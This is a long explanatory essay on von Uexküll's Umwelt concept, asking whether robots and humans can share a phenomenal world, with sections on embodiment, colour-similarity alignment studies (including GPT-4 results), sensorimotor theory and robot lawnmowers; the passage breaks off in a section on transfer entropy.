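# Whether robots and humans can share a phenomenal world, and how a common environment supports social interaction between them

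## The question, the two arguments and the ideas they use

A phenomenal world is the world as a subject experiences it, rather than as physics describes it. Philosophers, biologists and roboticists have asked whether a robot could have such a world, and whether a robot and a human could share one. Some think the answer determines whether people and robots can communicate or only react to each other.

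A person and a wheeled robot are crossing the same room towards a closed glass door. The robot navigates by lidar, which sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time the reflected light takes to return. Clear glass lets most of the light through, so many pulses come back from the corridor behind the door, and the robot's map may show open floor where the pane is. The person sees a frame, a handle and a faint reflection, and reaches for the handle. Both are in the same physical room, and the same pane would stop either of them. But the handle may not affect anything the robot does, and the robot's distance readings don't affect what the person sees. In what sense, then, do the two share a world?

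### The tick and the functional cycle

The Baltic-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) built a theory around a similar question about animals. In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934), he asked readers to imagine blowing a soap bubble around each creature in a flowering meadow. Each bubble contains everything that the creature perceives and acts on. If an observer could step inside, many features of the meadow would disappear and the rest would relate to one another in new ways. He called the bubble's contents the creature's Umwelt, the part of the surroundings that an organism's senses, actions and needs make meaningful to it.

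His best-known example is the tick. A mated female, blind and deaf, climbs to the tip of a twig and waits for a mammal. She may wait a long time. Von Uexküll reports that the Zoological Institute in Rostock kept ticks alive for eighteen years without food. When a mammal passes, she drops onto it, finds bare skin, drinks its blood, falls to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

To explain how she manages this with so little equipment, von Uexküll used what he called the functional cycle. Some property of an object affects a sense organ and becomes a perceptual cue, which sets off an action. The action changes the object, or the animal's contact with it. That change removes the cue, which ends the action. In the newer English translation of the same booklet, von Uexküll (2010), *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, the rule reads "The effect mark extinguishes the perception mark",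 where the effect mark is whatever the action leaves on the object. Acting on one property can remove another because both belong to a single object whose structure connects them. For example, a bird that swallows a red berry for its sugar also removes the red colour.

The tick's meal consists of three such cycles in a row:

1. The skin glands of mammals give off butyric acid. Its smell is the cue for the tick to let go with her legs, and she falls. Hitting the hair produces a new cue, one of touch, which displaces the smell.
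2. The touch of hair sets her running about. This lasts until she reaches a bare patch, where warmth displaces touch.
3. Warmth sets off boring and drinking.

The mammal goes on smelling of butyric acid throughout, of course. What ends is the hold of the smell on the tick's behaviour. If she lands on something cold she climbs back up and waits again, and experiments with artificial membranes showed that she will drink any liquid of the right temperature, blood or not. (The zoology is that of the 1930s. Many ticks grab a passing host rather than drop on it, and the case serves better as a model than as natural history.)

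Only three of the hundreds of effects that a mammal's body has on its surroundings matter to the tick. Von Uexküll thought that this poverty was an advantage because it made the tick's actions certain. Ziemke and Sharkey (2001), who apply his theory to robots in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, point out that it also means a mammal need not exist for the tick as a single thing. The tick may encounter only three bearers of meaning, one after another, which a human observer knows to be parts of one animal.

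That observer is describing what von Uexküll called the Umgebung, the animal's surroundings, from which its Umwelt is cut out. (The 2010 translation prints "environment" for Umwelt, which is confusing because in ordinary English two animals can share an environment.) Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, adds two ecological terms. An organism's habitat is its surroundings as an outside observer describes them, and its niche is its species' function within the ecosystem. Neither is the world the organism itself experiences. The glass door belongs to the office workers' habitat whether or not anyone in the building notices it.

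Von Uexküll wrote that the surroundings a zoologist sees around a tick are only the zoologist's own human Umwelt, and he called it an illusion that all living beings exist in one space and one time. One can use his distinction between Umwelt and surroundings without accepting these claims, as most of the roboticists who have borrowed it do. But anyone who treats "the same environment" as plainly given disagrees with him.

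### Experience and function

"Umwelt" has carried two meanings from the start, and a good deal of the later disagreement about robots comes from running them together.

One meaning concerns experience. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the usual definition in his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, where he wrote that a creature has conscious experience if there is something it is like, for the creature itself, to be that creature. Presumably there is something it is like to be a bat finding a moth by echo, but not to be a stone. Nagel chose the bat because people can learn any amount about its sonar and still not know what perceiving by sonar is like. Emmeche makes the same point about the bat in von Uexküll's terms, saying that science gives us an indirect, functional picture of the bat's Umwelt and that this picture is a model inside our own Umwelt.

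Emmeche uses "Umwelt" to mean a phenomenal world, and many of von Uexküll's readers agree. *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (Feiten, 2022) describes Umwelten as worlds of subjective experience, private and unique to each living subject. In *Uexküllian phenomenology*, Tønnessen treats it as the basic premise of Umwelt theory that a genuine first-person perspective exists throughout the living world, including in ticks.

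In the other meaning, a functional Umwelt is the set of differences in the surroundings that an agent can detect and act on, whether or not it feels anything. Von Uexküll himself moved towards this meaning in his research. He compared the tick to a gourmet who picks the raisins out of a cake, then said that he was not asking how raisins taste to the gourmet or how butyric acid smells to the tick. He noted only that each had become a cue. A researcher can establish this by experiment, with membranes and warm liquids, without settling whether a tick experiences anything.

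Engineers have readily adopted the functional sense. *Constructing the Umwelt* (2025) presents a planning system for machines that keeps a sparse set of signs relevant to its next action, whereas other systems reconstruct a scene pixel by pixel. It compares this to the tick's sensitivity to butyric acid. The paper uses the phrase "subjective world of meaning", but the comparison doesn't require the planner to feel anything. Ordinary speakers seem to make a similar distinction. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), explanations that mentioned scanning and using sensors were over-represented for the robot that looked least human. The researchers suspect that people choose these words, which are closer to measuring than to perceiving, to avoid treating the machine as a person.

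### What a robot does

A robot has sensors, a controller and actuators. The sensors turn physical quantities, such as light, pressure or the return time of a laser pulse, into electrical signals. The controller turns those signals into commands. The actuators, usually motors, turn the commands into movement, which changes what the sensors pick up next.

The controller can be very simple. Emmeche describes the simplest of the vehicles that the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg imagined in 1984. It has a heat sensor at the front connected to a motor at the back, so that it moves faster where it is warmer. Friction slows it in cool places and may stop it where it is cold. A person watching it swim about in a pond would say that it dislikes warm water. If the vehicle has two sensors and two motors, the wiring also determines its direction. It turns away from a heat source when each sensor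 is connected to the motor on its own side, and turns towards the source and runs into it when the connections are crossed.

A robot's internal state can also change how it responds to a signal. Between 1948 and 1950 W. Grey Walter built two electronic "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, each with one light cell and one touch contact. According to Ziemke and Sharkey, they usually approached moderate light and backed away from bright light, but when their batteries ran low, the bright lamp in their hutch attracted them and they went in to recharge. *Designing a minimalist socially aware robotic agent for the home* (2014) describes a similarly simple household robot. It used the amount of light it sensed to measure how dirty the floor was, its bump sensors to detect when to change direction and its cliff sensors to stop short of the stairs. Its functional Umwelt, made up of light, bumps and edges,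 is about as limited as the tick's.

*On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms* (Ziemke, 2002) sets out the similarities between robots and organisms that the semiotician Winfried Nöth listed. Both sense only part of their physical surroundings, process stimuli selectively, and have organs or modules for perceiving and acting. Both can also have internal representations of their Umwelt. These similarities are enough to give a robot a functional Umwelt. Whether a robot also has a phenomenal world is a separate dispute. Von Uexküll would have said no, because he compared an animal to the engineer who operates a machine, never to the machine.

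### The argument from difference

The case against a shared world, and against communication, runs as follows:

1. An agent's body and internal processes fix its experienced world.
2. A robot's body and internal processes differ from a human being's.
3. So a robot's experienced world, if it has one, differs from ours.
4. Communication needs a shared experienced world.
5. So humans and robots cannot truly communicate.

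The first premise comes from theories of embodiment, which hold that an agent's perception and thought depend on its body. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version in which perceiving means mastering sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory input changes as the perceiver moves. For example, the outline of a cup narrows and widens as one walks round it. These regularities depend on how a body can move and where its senses are, so if an agent's body cannot perform certain actions, certain distinctions do not exist for that agent as meaningful features. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, applies this family of views to Nagel's bat. On these views, the bat's experience is inaccessible to us partly because its senses differ from ours, but also because the whole loop through which it acts on the world and perceives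 the result is different.

A robot with a human shape still differs from a person. The android Erica can pass at a glance for a woman, but *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* (2018) notes that such a body has comparatively few muscles and tendons, no actuators that get sore from overuse, no pain sensors and no sweat glands. Ziemke adds that robot bodies do not grow, and that their hardware and software do not form a unit in the way a living body does. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who inferred from von Uexküll that "each robot species with its own distinctly nonhuman sensor suites" will have its own Merkwelt, the perceptual half of an Umwelt. Ziemke also asks why, if a humanoid did have a phenomenal Umwelt, we should expect it to be human-like.

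Ziemke stops there. The step from different worlds to failed communication needs a further premise, that a word or gesture conveys a meaning only when both parties can tie it to the same kind of experience. If a robot says "glass", the word relates to grip forces and camera images for the robot, but to coolness, thirst and the risk of a cut for the person who hears it. A defender of the argument would say that the two have exchanged a sound but no common meaning, and that "truly" in the conclusion marks this difference. The conclusion does not depend on robots having experience, because a robot without an experienced world has none to share.

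### The argument from other species

The reply begins from a fact that von Uexküll insisted on more than anyone:

1. Species differ in their Umwelten.
2. Members of some different species nevertheless communicate.
3. A common environment makes this possible.
4. Robots can couple to that environment too.

Here, two systems are coupled when the state of each affects how the other changes. A later section gives the formal account. The reply's conclusion is that differences between their experienced worlds do not by themselves rule out communication between humans and robots.

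Von Uexküll himself gives an example that supports this. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz raised a jackdaw named Tschock, which as a young bird followed him about and called to him when it wanted food. Later it danced its courtship dance in front of the maid. Before a longer flight, it tried to get Lorenz to come along by flying straight up just behind his back, as jackdaws do. The bird's Umwelt presumably differed from his, since tame jackdaws like Tschock would attack a pair of black swimming trunks if someone carried them past. Still, Lorenz heard the call as a request and could answer it with food.

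The bird and the man shared air that carried sound, food that one could hand to the other, and a place where each could see the other move. Engineers can build a channel of the same general kind. *Embodied Communication* (2026) analyses a set-up in which an agent communicates by putting its physical surroundings into one of several agreed states, without sending a dedicated signal. The receiver reads the message from its own sensors. The sender does not need to sense anything the way the receiver does, as long as the receiver can tell the states apart.

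Robots can enter into such relations because of what they are made of. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defines an embodied agent as one whose sensors, actuators and policy (the rule that picks its actions) are part of the environment's state. Ziemke, in *Are Robots Embodied?*, lists structural coupling between agent and environment as one of five notions of embodiment in use. Sandry, in *Re-evaluating the form and communication of social robots*, discusses robots of many shapes, including plainly machinelike ones, that people readily interpret as socially aware and communicative. On the example of the glass, *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* grants that the robot's "glass" rests on very different experience, but holds that a robot which can recognise a glass, fill it and hand it to someone has acquired the concept.

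In both arguments, different bodies go with different Umwelten. The arguments differ on whether communication needs a shared experienced world. Part of this disagreement may come from the word "communicate", which covers anything from a call that reliably brings food to an exchange in which each party understands what the other means. A defender of the argument from difference can accept everything that happened between Lorenz and Tschock and reply that the bird got its food without either of them knowing what the call was like for the other.

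## What it means to share a world

Two agents can share a world in at least five senses. A person and a robot share one in the weakest sense just by being in the same room, but it may be impossible to check whether even two people share one in the strongest sense.

1. Two agents have the same physical surroundings if the same objects and events can affect both their bodies. A person and a pond-skater at the edge of one pond do. But the insect can walk on the water and the person can't, as McGann (2014) notes in *Enacting a social ecology*.
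2. They have the same affordances if the surroundings offer both of them the same possibilities for action. (The psychologist James J. Gibson coined "affordance" for such a possibility, which depends on the agent's body as well as on the object.) Two people at a kitchen shelf can both lift, fill and drink from every mug on it. If one of them is red-green colour-blind, though, the red mug and the green mug may look much more alike to that person than to the other.
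3. They have the same structure of perceived similarities if they agree on how alike things are, for example that orange is closer to red than to blue. Two people might agree on every such comparison although a tomato looks to one of them the way fresh grass looks to the other. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum, and Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, traces a version of it to John Locke.
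4. They have the same felt qualities if what it is like to perceive a thing is the same for both. Two strangers at opposite ends of a beach could have exactly matching experiences of one sunset without either knowing that the other was there.
5. They have joint attention if they attend to one thing and each is responsive to the other's attention to it. The strangers get this far once one of them catches the other's eye and nods towards the sun.

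Joint attention requires only some of the other items on this list. Both agents must be able to pick out the same object, and each must be able to detect what the other is attending to. Their surroundings must therefore overlap, though a shared screen on a video call is enough. Their affordances must also overlap, since each has to be able to look at the object, touch it or point to it. Their similarity judgements don't have to match. A colour-blind man and his daughter can follow the same kite, each knowing that the other is following it, while disagreeing about whether its tail matches its body in colour. Matching felt qualities can't be required either, because then nobody could tell whether they had ever attended to anything together.

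Whether a robot can take part in joint attention depends on what "responsive" means. A robot is responsive in a functional sense if it tracks a person's gaze, turns its camera to the same object and checks whether the person has noticed. Someone who thinks joint attention requires two experiencing subjects will say this is not enough.

### One habitat and many Umwelten

Ecological psychologists, following Gibson, hold that animals live in one real environment and perceive its affordances directly. Enactivists hold that each living thing brings forth its own meaningful world through its activity. Enactivists have suspected ecological psychologists of leaving out the animal's own perspective, while ecological psychologists have suspected enactivists of leaving out the world. In 2018 Edward Baggs and Anthony Chemero proposed that the two groups were using "environment" to mean different things,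 and that both exist.

One is the habitat, which they define as "a set of resources for a typical, or ideal, member of a species". The other is the Umwelt, the "meaningful, lived surroundings of a given individual". James (2020), in *Bringing Forth Within*, quotes both definitions and explains how affordances differ between the two. In a habitat they last for generations and exert selection pressure on the species. In an Umwelt they exist only while the animal lives, and they change as it gains or loses skills. (Emmeche used "habitat" more broadly.)

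Baggs and Chemero give the example of a newspaper, which affords reading only to people who can read its language. A Finnish newspaper on a café table belongs to the human habitat, because a typical human can learn to read Finnish. It affords swatting a fly, but not reading, in the Umwelt of a customer who hasn't learned the language. Two customers can therefore share a habitat while their Umwelten differ.

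This works well for two people but less well for two species. A habitat is always the habitat of a particular species, so a person and a pond-skater at the same pond have different habitats. A robot belongs to no species, though one could describe a floor as it is for a typical robot vacuum of a given model. On this scheme, a person and a robot share only their physical surroundings and whatever appears in both descriptions, such as a level floor to move across. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* (2020) raises the related objection that neither ecological psychology nor enactivism specifies the structure of the environment beyond its relations to the typical capacities of the perceiving organisms.

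McGann writes that two agents share an environment to the extent that they can perceive and act on it in a similar manner. Sharing is therefore a matter of degree, and he expects it to hold for many animals of different species. Following Gibson, he reasons that perceivers move about, so although two of them cannot occupy the same viewpoint at once, each can move to where the other was.

People also make their surroundings easier to share. McGann borrows the psychologist Roger Barker's idea of a behaviour setting, which is a standing pattern of behaviour together with the place that supports it, such as a mathematics lesson, a religious service or a football match. The walls, furniture arrangement and timetable steer people towards the same few actions, which they have learned through their upbringing. Barker's team recorded the daily behaviour of residents in a small town and found that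 one person's behaviour varied more between settings than different people's behaviour varied within a setting. This evidence comes from one town and concerns only behaviour, so it can't show that the pupils in a lesson experience it alike. But it does suggest that architects and teachers create much of what two people share in a classroom, and designers could in principle arrange a room for people and robots in the same way.

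In a later paper, *Convergently Emergent*, McGann (2020) adds that two descriptions of the environment imply two descriptions of the agent. The habitat is the environment of a generic member of the species, and the Umwelt is that of an individual with a history. So asking whether a human and a certain model of robot share an environment may give a different answer from asking whether Anna shares one with the robot that has spent a year mapping her flat.

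*Mind After Uexküll* (Feiten, 2020) makes the sharpest criticism of Baggs and Chemero, arguing that what they call an Umwelt is not what von Uexküll meant. Von Uexküll sometimes wrote as if an Umwelt were a piece cut out of the surroundings, but according to Feiten he far more often wrote that the organism constructs it. On this view, which von Uexküll modelled on Kant, the nervous system turns physical stimuli into signs, and the organism then projects the signs outwards and experiences them as properties of things. The organism has to construct even space, and von Uexküll thought that people experience three dimensions because of the three semicircular canals of the inner ear, which he compared to a system of coordinates.

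Feiten also objects that if the physical world has no meaning in it, as Baggs and Chemero say, then the environment can't have any either, because they describe it as a subset of the physical world. Individual organisms have experiences, but as far as anyone knows, species don't.

Baggs and Chemero's definition of the habitat answers the point about subsets, at least for affordances. They define the habitat relative to a potential actor, so it can have relational properties that a physical description doesn't include, such as a stone's being within reach of an arm seventy centimetres long. This is enough for the functional Umwelt, but Feiten still seems to be right about experience, because a stone can also be within reach of a crane that feels nothing.

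Chemero later wrote a paper with his critic. In *Worlds Apart?*, Feiten, Holland and Chemero (2020) identify two questions behind most misreadings of von Uexküll: whether an Umwelt belongs to an individual or a species, and whether the animal selects it or constructs it. They also argue that construction is not arbitrary, because an organism's needs and material surroundings constrain it. If so, creatures with similar bodies in similar places could construct similar worlds, and researchers can try to find out how similar those worlds are.

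### Comparing experiences without common labels

Researchers cannot directly compare two people's experiences, but they can ask each person how similar various pairs of colours look and record the answers in a table of distances, with smaller numbers for more similar pairs. They usually compare two such tables by correlating them entry by entry, so that one person's rating of red and orange is matched with the other's. This method assumes that one person's red corresponds to the other's, which is what is in doubt.

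Gromov–Wasserstein alignment avoids the assumption. It takes the two tables with the names of the items removed, and searches for the way of matching items that best preserves the distances between them. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, give the quantity to minimise:

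$$\text{GWD}=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in the first table, and $D'_{kl}$ is the distance between items $k$ and $l$ in the second. Each entry $\Gamma_{ik}$ of the matching matrix $\Gamma$ is the weight with which item $i$ is matched to item $k$, which can be read roughly as the probability that they correspond. Every item has the same total weight, so none can be left out. The sum grows whenever two items that are close together in one table are matched to two that are far apart in the other.

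Suppose the first table has three items with distances AB = 1, BC = 2 and AC = 3, and the second has XY = 2, YZ = 1 and XZ = 3. Alphabetical order suggests matching A with X. The distances suggest otherwise:

| Pair | Distance | If A goes with Z, B with Y, C with X | If A goes with X, B with Y, C with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | ZY = 1 | XY = 2 |
| BC | 2 | YX = 2 | YZ = 1 |
| AC | 3 | ZX = 3 | XZ = 3 |

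Matching A with Z, B with Y and C with X preserves every distance, so the sum is zero. None of the other five one-to-one matchings gives zero. In the alphabetical matching, the distances for two pairs are off by 1 each. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so there are four squared errors of 1. Each is multiplied by 1/3 × 1/3 because each item has a weight of 1/3, which gives a sum of 4/9.

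Now suppose the distances are symmetric, with AB = BC = 1 and AC = 2 in the first table, and XY = YZ = 1 and XZ = 2 in the second. B still has to go with Y, because each is the middle item. But A can go with either X or Z, because the difference between the tables is zero both ways. The distances therefore can't be used to determine which matching is right, however many judgements one collects.

The inverted spectrum raises the same difficulty. If human colour similarities were symmetric, so that exchanging red with green and blue with yellow left every distance unchanged, a person with exchanged experiences would give the same ratings as everyone else, and no comparison of structures could reveal the exchange. But human colour space seems to be asymmetric. The most vivid yellow, for instance, is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and so closer to white. Someone who saw lemons as others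 see cobalt glass would rate lemons as very unlike snow, and an alignment without labels would pair that person's lemon yellow with other people's cobalt.

An asymmetrical colour structure rules out some swaps among the ordinary colours, but it can't rule out a person whose colours are all unlike anyone else's yet stand in the same relations to one another. Some philosophers think such a person is impossible, because a felt quality is just its position among the others, so people with the same structure have the same felt qualities. Others, including Allen, think two people could have the same structure and still see different colours.

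### Colour judgements by people and language models

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, ran the comparison on a large scale. They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind, and checked these reports with a modified Ishihara test, which uses plates of coloured dots. Participants rated online how different pairs of colours looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. No participant rated more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings and compared groups rather than individuals.

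They drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision, aligned the groups' colour structures without labels, and repeated this with 20 random draws. On average, 51 per cent of the colours in one group were matched to the same colour in the other, compared with 1.1 per cent expected by chance. The right colour was among the three best candidates in 83 per cent of cases and among the five best in 94 per cent, so many of the misses were evidently near misses. If the structure had been symmetric at this level of detail, the alignment should often have settled on an exchanged set of colours, and it did not.

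According to the study passage quoted in IFLScience's *Is my red the same as yours?*, groups of colour-blind participants could be aligned with one another but not with people who have typical vision. The agreement among the colour-blind groups suggests that their ratings were not merely noisier.

Kawakita and colleagues do not take a match as proof that two people have the same experiences, though they conjecture that a mismatch implies different ones. They also concede that ratings may reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look. Participants who grew up with the same colour words could agree partly for that reason. Testing people who know fewer colour words is one way to reduce this influence. *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children* (2025) describes a version of the task for small children, with four grades of similarity and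 a simple visual interface. Pooling judgements across participants also hides individual differences. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, instead fitted a separate three-dimensional colour space to each participant's judgements of 58 colours.

Evidence for common structure comes from brain imaging as well as ratings. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* reports an experiment in which researchers aligned people's brain activity using only their responses to black-and-white patterns. They could then predict which colour a person was looking at from other people's brain responses to colour.

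In the 2024 paper, two language models, GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4, did the colour task. They received each colour as a hex code, the six-character label that web designers use, and rated how different the two colours in each pair were. The researchers averaged five runs per model. They also calculated distances in two standard colour systems: RGB, which specifies how much red, green and blue light to mix, and LAB, which engineers designed to follow perceived differences. The table compares the models, the colour systems and the colour-blind participants with people who have typical vision.

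| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation, entry by entry | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind participants | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Chance is about 1.1 per cent. The LAB row shows why the method matters, because its correlation is close to GPT-4's, yet hardly any of its colours are matched to their counterparts. A correlation can be high because the broad groups agree, with reds near reds and far from blues, even when the arrangement inside each group is wrong.

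GPT-4's 91.4 per cent match with people and the 51 per cent match between two human groups don't show that the model is more like people than people are like one another. The model's ratings were compared with the average of all 426 participants, which is much less noisy than the average of 128, and the two papers prepared their tables differently. The researchers say they don't know whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do, since they had only its answers. The structure may have come from human writing about colour, or from writing together with images. The match was slightly lower when they showed a version of the model coloured patches instead of codes.

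Despite these reservations, the answers of a system with no eyes and no human body had nearly the same similarity structure as those of typical human observers. As Allen says, it doesn't follow that such a system has conscious colour experience. So an agent can share similarity structure with people, at least as measured by ratings, whether or not it shares any felt quality with them.

### Colour-blind and blind people

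In the same table, GPT-4 matches typical observers on the similarities among 93 colours far better than people with red-green colour-blindness do. Yet people don't ordinarily say that a chatbot shares our world and colour-blind people don't, so they can't mean agreement about colour similarities when they talk about sharing a world.

Colour-blind people have the same physical surroundings as everyone else and nearly the same affordances. The affordances differ only where colour alone carries the information, as when a charger's light turns from red to green, and a designer can remove that difference by adding a symbol. Colour-blind people's judgements of colour similarity differ in detail from other people's, and their experience of reds and greens probably differs too, if the conjecture about mismatched structures is right. They can still attend to a thing together with someone else, and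 find out in conversation that the two of them see it differently.

Blindness from birth is a harder test, because it removes a whole sense. Blind and sighted people still have the same surroundings, but only some of the affordances are the same for both. A blind reader of Braille can't read a printed page, for example, and few sighted people can read Braille. The blind person is sometimes better equipped, since one tap of a white cane detects a glass door that a lidar may miss and that sighted people occasionally walk into.

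A person who has never seen colours can still learn from others that orange lies between red and yellow. Words probably convey perceptual structure better for some subjects than for others. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applied the same alignment method to people's visual judgements and verbal descriptions of materials, and found that broad categories corresponded but individual items did not. Someone blind from birth lacks the felt qualities of colour, and no description supplies them. But a blind child and a sighted parent can still have joint attention. When both have their hands on a toy, each can tell from the other's fingers and voice what the other is attending to.

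The argument from difference includes the premise that communication needs a shared experienced world. If this means that both parties must have the same felt qualities for whatever they talk about, blind people are a counterexample, since they talk with sighted people about red traffic lights and are understood. A weaker version of the premise, which requires only some overlap, avoids the counterexample. Blind and sighted people presumably both know warmth, hunger, tiredness and pain, and much of their communication may depend on that. The case of blind people shows that two humans can communicate without sharing the felt qualities of one sense, but we can't remove all the other felt qualities they share to test whether they could still communicate.

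## Whether different bodies give different worlds

The first premise of the argument from difference is that an agent's body and internal processes determine the world it experiences. Bodies clearly affect experience, since a person without working eyes doesn't see, but the premise is a stronger claim and needs an explanation of how having a particular body could determine what the world is like for an agent. The sensorimotor account of perception attempts to explain this in detail.

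### Perceiving by moving

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) begin by asking why seeing is so unlike hearing when the eye and the ear both send the brain nerve impulses. The traditional answer, which goes back to the physiologist Johannes Müller, is that the impulses travel along different nerves to different parts of the brain. O'Regan and Noë think this leaves the question unanswered, because nobody has explained what makes the signals in one set of nerves visual.

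Their own answer is that the senses differ in how their signals change when the perceiver moves. They imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The lights and dials no longer make sense, but by pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can work out which lights belong to the cameras and which levers move the arms. The brain is in a similar position. When the eyes turn, the image on the retina shifts and distorts, and when they close it goes blank, but neither movement affects sound. Turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. On this account, seeing is exploring the surroundings with a practical grasp of how visual signals change with movement. It is a skill like riding a bicycle, and few people could describe the rules they follow.

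Some of these regularities depend on the sense organ, as when a blink removes the whole image. Others depend on the object, as when walking round a mug brings its handle into view and then hides it. A change of body alters the first kind of regularity much more than the second. When an eye moves along a straight line that crosses its whole field of view, the same light receptors stay on the line, so the signal doesn't change. O'Regan and Noë point out that this would hold even if the retina were corrugated or the optic nerve scrambled. It would also hold for a robot's camera with a badly distorting lens. Two agents with very different eyes could therefore both discover that an edge is straight by moving their eyes along it.

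O'Regan and Noë describe an experiment by Lenay in which the same thing happens with distance. A blind or blindfolded person wears a single light sensor on one finger and hears a beep, or feels a vibration, whenever the finger points straight at a lamp. Users soon say they notice lamps in front of them rather than beeps or vibrations. It makes no difference where on the body they feel the vibration, and they can feel that a lamp is there even when the device gives no signal.

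If the sensor is on the forearm instead, the geometry is simple. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the line of the shoulders and the upper arm, $\varepsilon$ the angle inside the elbow, and $L$ the distance to a lamp straight ahead of the shoulder, measured in upper-arm lengths. The forearm points at the lamp when

$$L=\sin\alpha+\cos\alpha\,\tan(\varepsilon-\alpha)$$

The lamp is 60 centimetres away. A person with a 30-centimetre upper arm ($L=2$) holds it out to the side and swings it halfway to the front, taking $\alpha$ from 0° to 45°. To keep pointing at the lamp, the person has to open the elbow from about 63° to 106°. A robot with a 60-centimetre upper arm ($L=1$) making the same swing has to open its elbow from 45° to only 67.5°. The person and the robot must follow different rules, but both rules give the lamp's distance as 60 centimetres.

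Taken strictly, the sensorimotor account implies that a child's world changes whenever its arms grow, and that no two adults have exactly the same world. But the account allows these differences to be small. O'Regan and Noë mention that for a while after someone gets new glasses, things seem to distort when they move their head. Nobody concludes that this person has temporarily stopped sharing a world with other people. If small bodily differences make only small differences to experience, the first premise is compatible with a lot of overlap between a person's world and a robot's.

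### A garden for a lawnmower

A robot lawnmower's body is very unlike a gardener's. Soma and Herstad, in *Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics*, describe one whose owners call it Roberto. They go through its sensors and ask, as von Uexküll did with the tick, what a garden consists of for something with only those sensors.

The mower moves irregularly inside a boundary cable laid around the edge of the lawn, and may cross the cable by a few centimetres before turning back. When it hits something, a crash sensor makes it stop and set off in another direction. If someone lifts it, the blades stop. A second cable runs straight out from the charging station and affects the mower only on its way to or from the station. The mower also registers its battery level and the time of day.

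Soma and Herstad conclude that every object in the mower's Umwelt is a "crash-object", and that no objects exist in it until the mower crashes. The mower stops and turns in the same way whether it hits a tree or a garden chair. The category of garden chair, as opposed to kitchen chair, comes from the human Umwelt and has no effect on the mower.

In late summer, apples fall on the lawn. The robot mower's crash sensor doesn't respond to them, so the mower runs over them, its blades jam and it shuts down until a person clears the blades. It also gets stuck on a small hill when the grass is wet. Von Uexküll held that every animal, however simple, fits its own world completely. A robot may not, because its designers chose its sensors for a lawn without fallen fruit.

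Soma and Herstad describe Roberto's functional Umwelt, which one can reasonably work out from a parts list and some observation of one machine in one garden. They do not claim that Roberto perceives anything as an animal does, and they call words like "perceive" metaphorical when applied to robots. The mower's functional Umwelt differs enormously from the gardener's, but much of the difference comes from how few sensors it has, and less from its wheels and plastic shell. If an engineer added a camera that detects apples, the apples would enter its functional Umwelt without any change in how the machine moves.

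In *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?*, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, considers what happens as engineers add sensors. The early Roombas he describes had a functional Umwelt about as limited as Roberto's. They responded to bumps, drops in the floor, infrared beams, the battery's voltage and a full dirt bin. Later models also had an upward-facing camera, which they used to build a map and keep track of where they had cleaned.

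Writing in 2017, Brooks expected future home robots to use smartphone parts, which would let them sense things that people can't. A robot might use the Bluetooth signal from a person's watch to notice them approaching from behind. Researchers at MIT had already detected people's breathing and heart rate from tiny changes in ordinary WiFi signals. An infrared camera could show where someone had recently been sitting. Such a robot would have a richer functional Umwelt than Roberto's, but not necessarily a more human one.

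Brooks was fairly sure that no robot built by then had any subjective experience. He preferred to talk about what a robot can sense, its Merkwelt, because this made it easier to leave consciousness out. This approach is also practical for robots, because engineers can trace a sensor's signal through the wiring and code, which nobody can do for an octopus.

Brooks also gives two examples of differences in perception that have little to do with bodies. A picture by Akiyoshi Kitaoka looks to people like a bowl of red strawberries, but Brooks found that only 122 of its 734,449 pixels have more red than either green or blue, and by at most 6 on a scale of 255. In the other example, researchers evolved images that look like random noise to people, but that an image classifier labelled as particular objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. The people and the classifier processed the same pixels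 differently, so giving a robot eyes like ours would not be enough to make it group things as we do.

### One body, several sets of regularities

Nor does a body by itself determine which sensorimotor regularities an agent will meet. *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* describes experiments with Puppy, a four-legged robot with a motor in each hip, angle sensors in its hips and knees and pressure sensors on its feet. The researchers wanted to know how strongly each motor or sensor signal was related to the later state of every other one. For this they used transfer entropy, which in its simplest form is

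$$T_{A\to B}=\sum p(b_{t+1},b_t,a_t)\,\log_2\frac{p(b_{t+1}\mid b_t,a_t)}{p(b_{t+1}\mid b_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the states of signals $A$ and $B$ at one moment, and $b_{t+1}$ is the state of $B$ at the next. The sum is over all combinations of these states. The sum is zero if knowing $a_t$ does not improve a prediction of $b_{t+1}$ from $b_t$.

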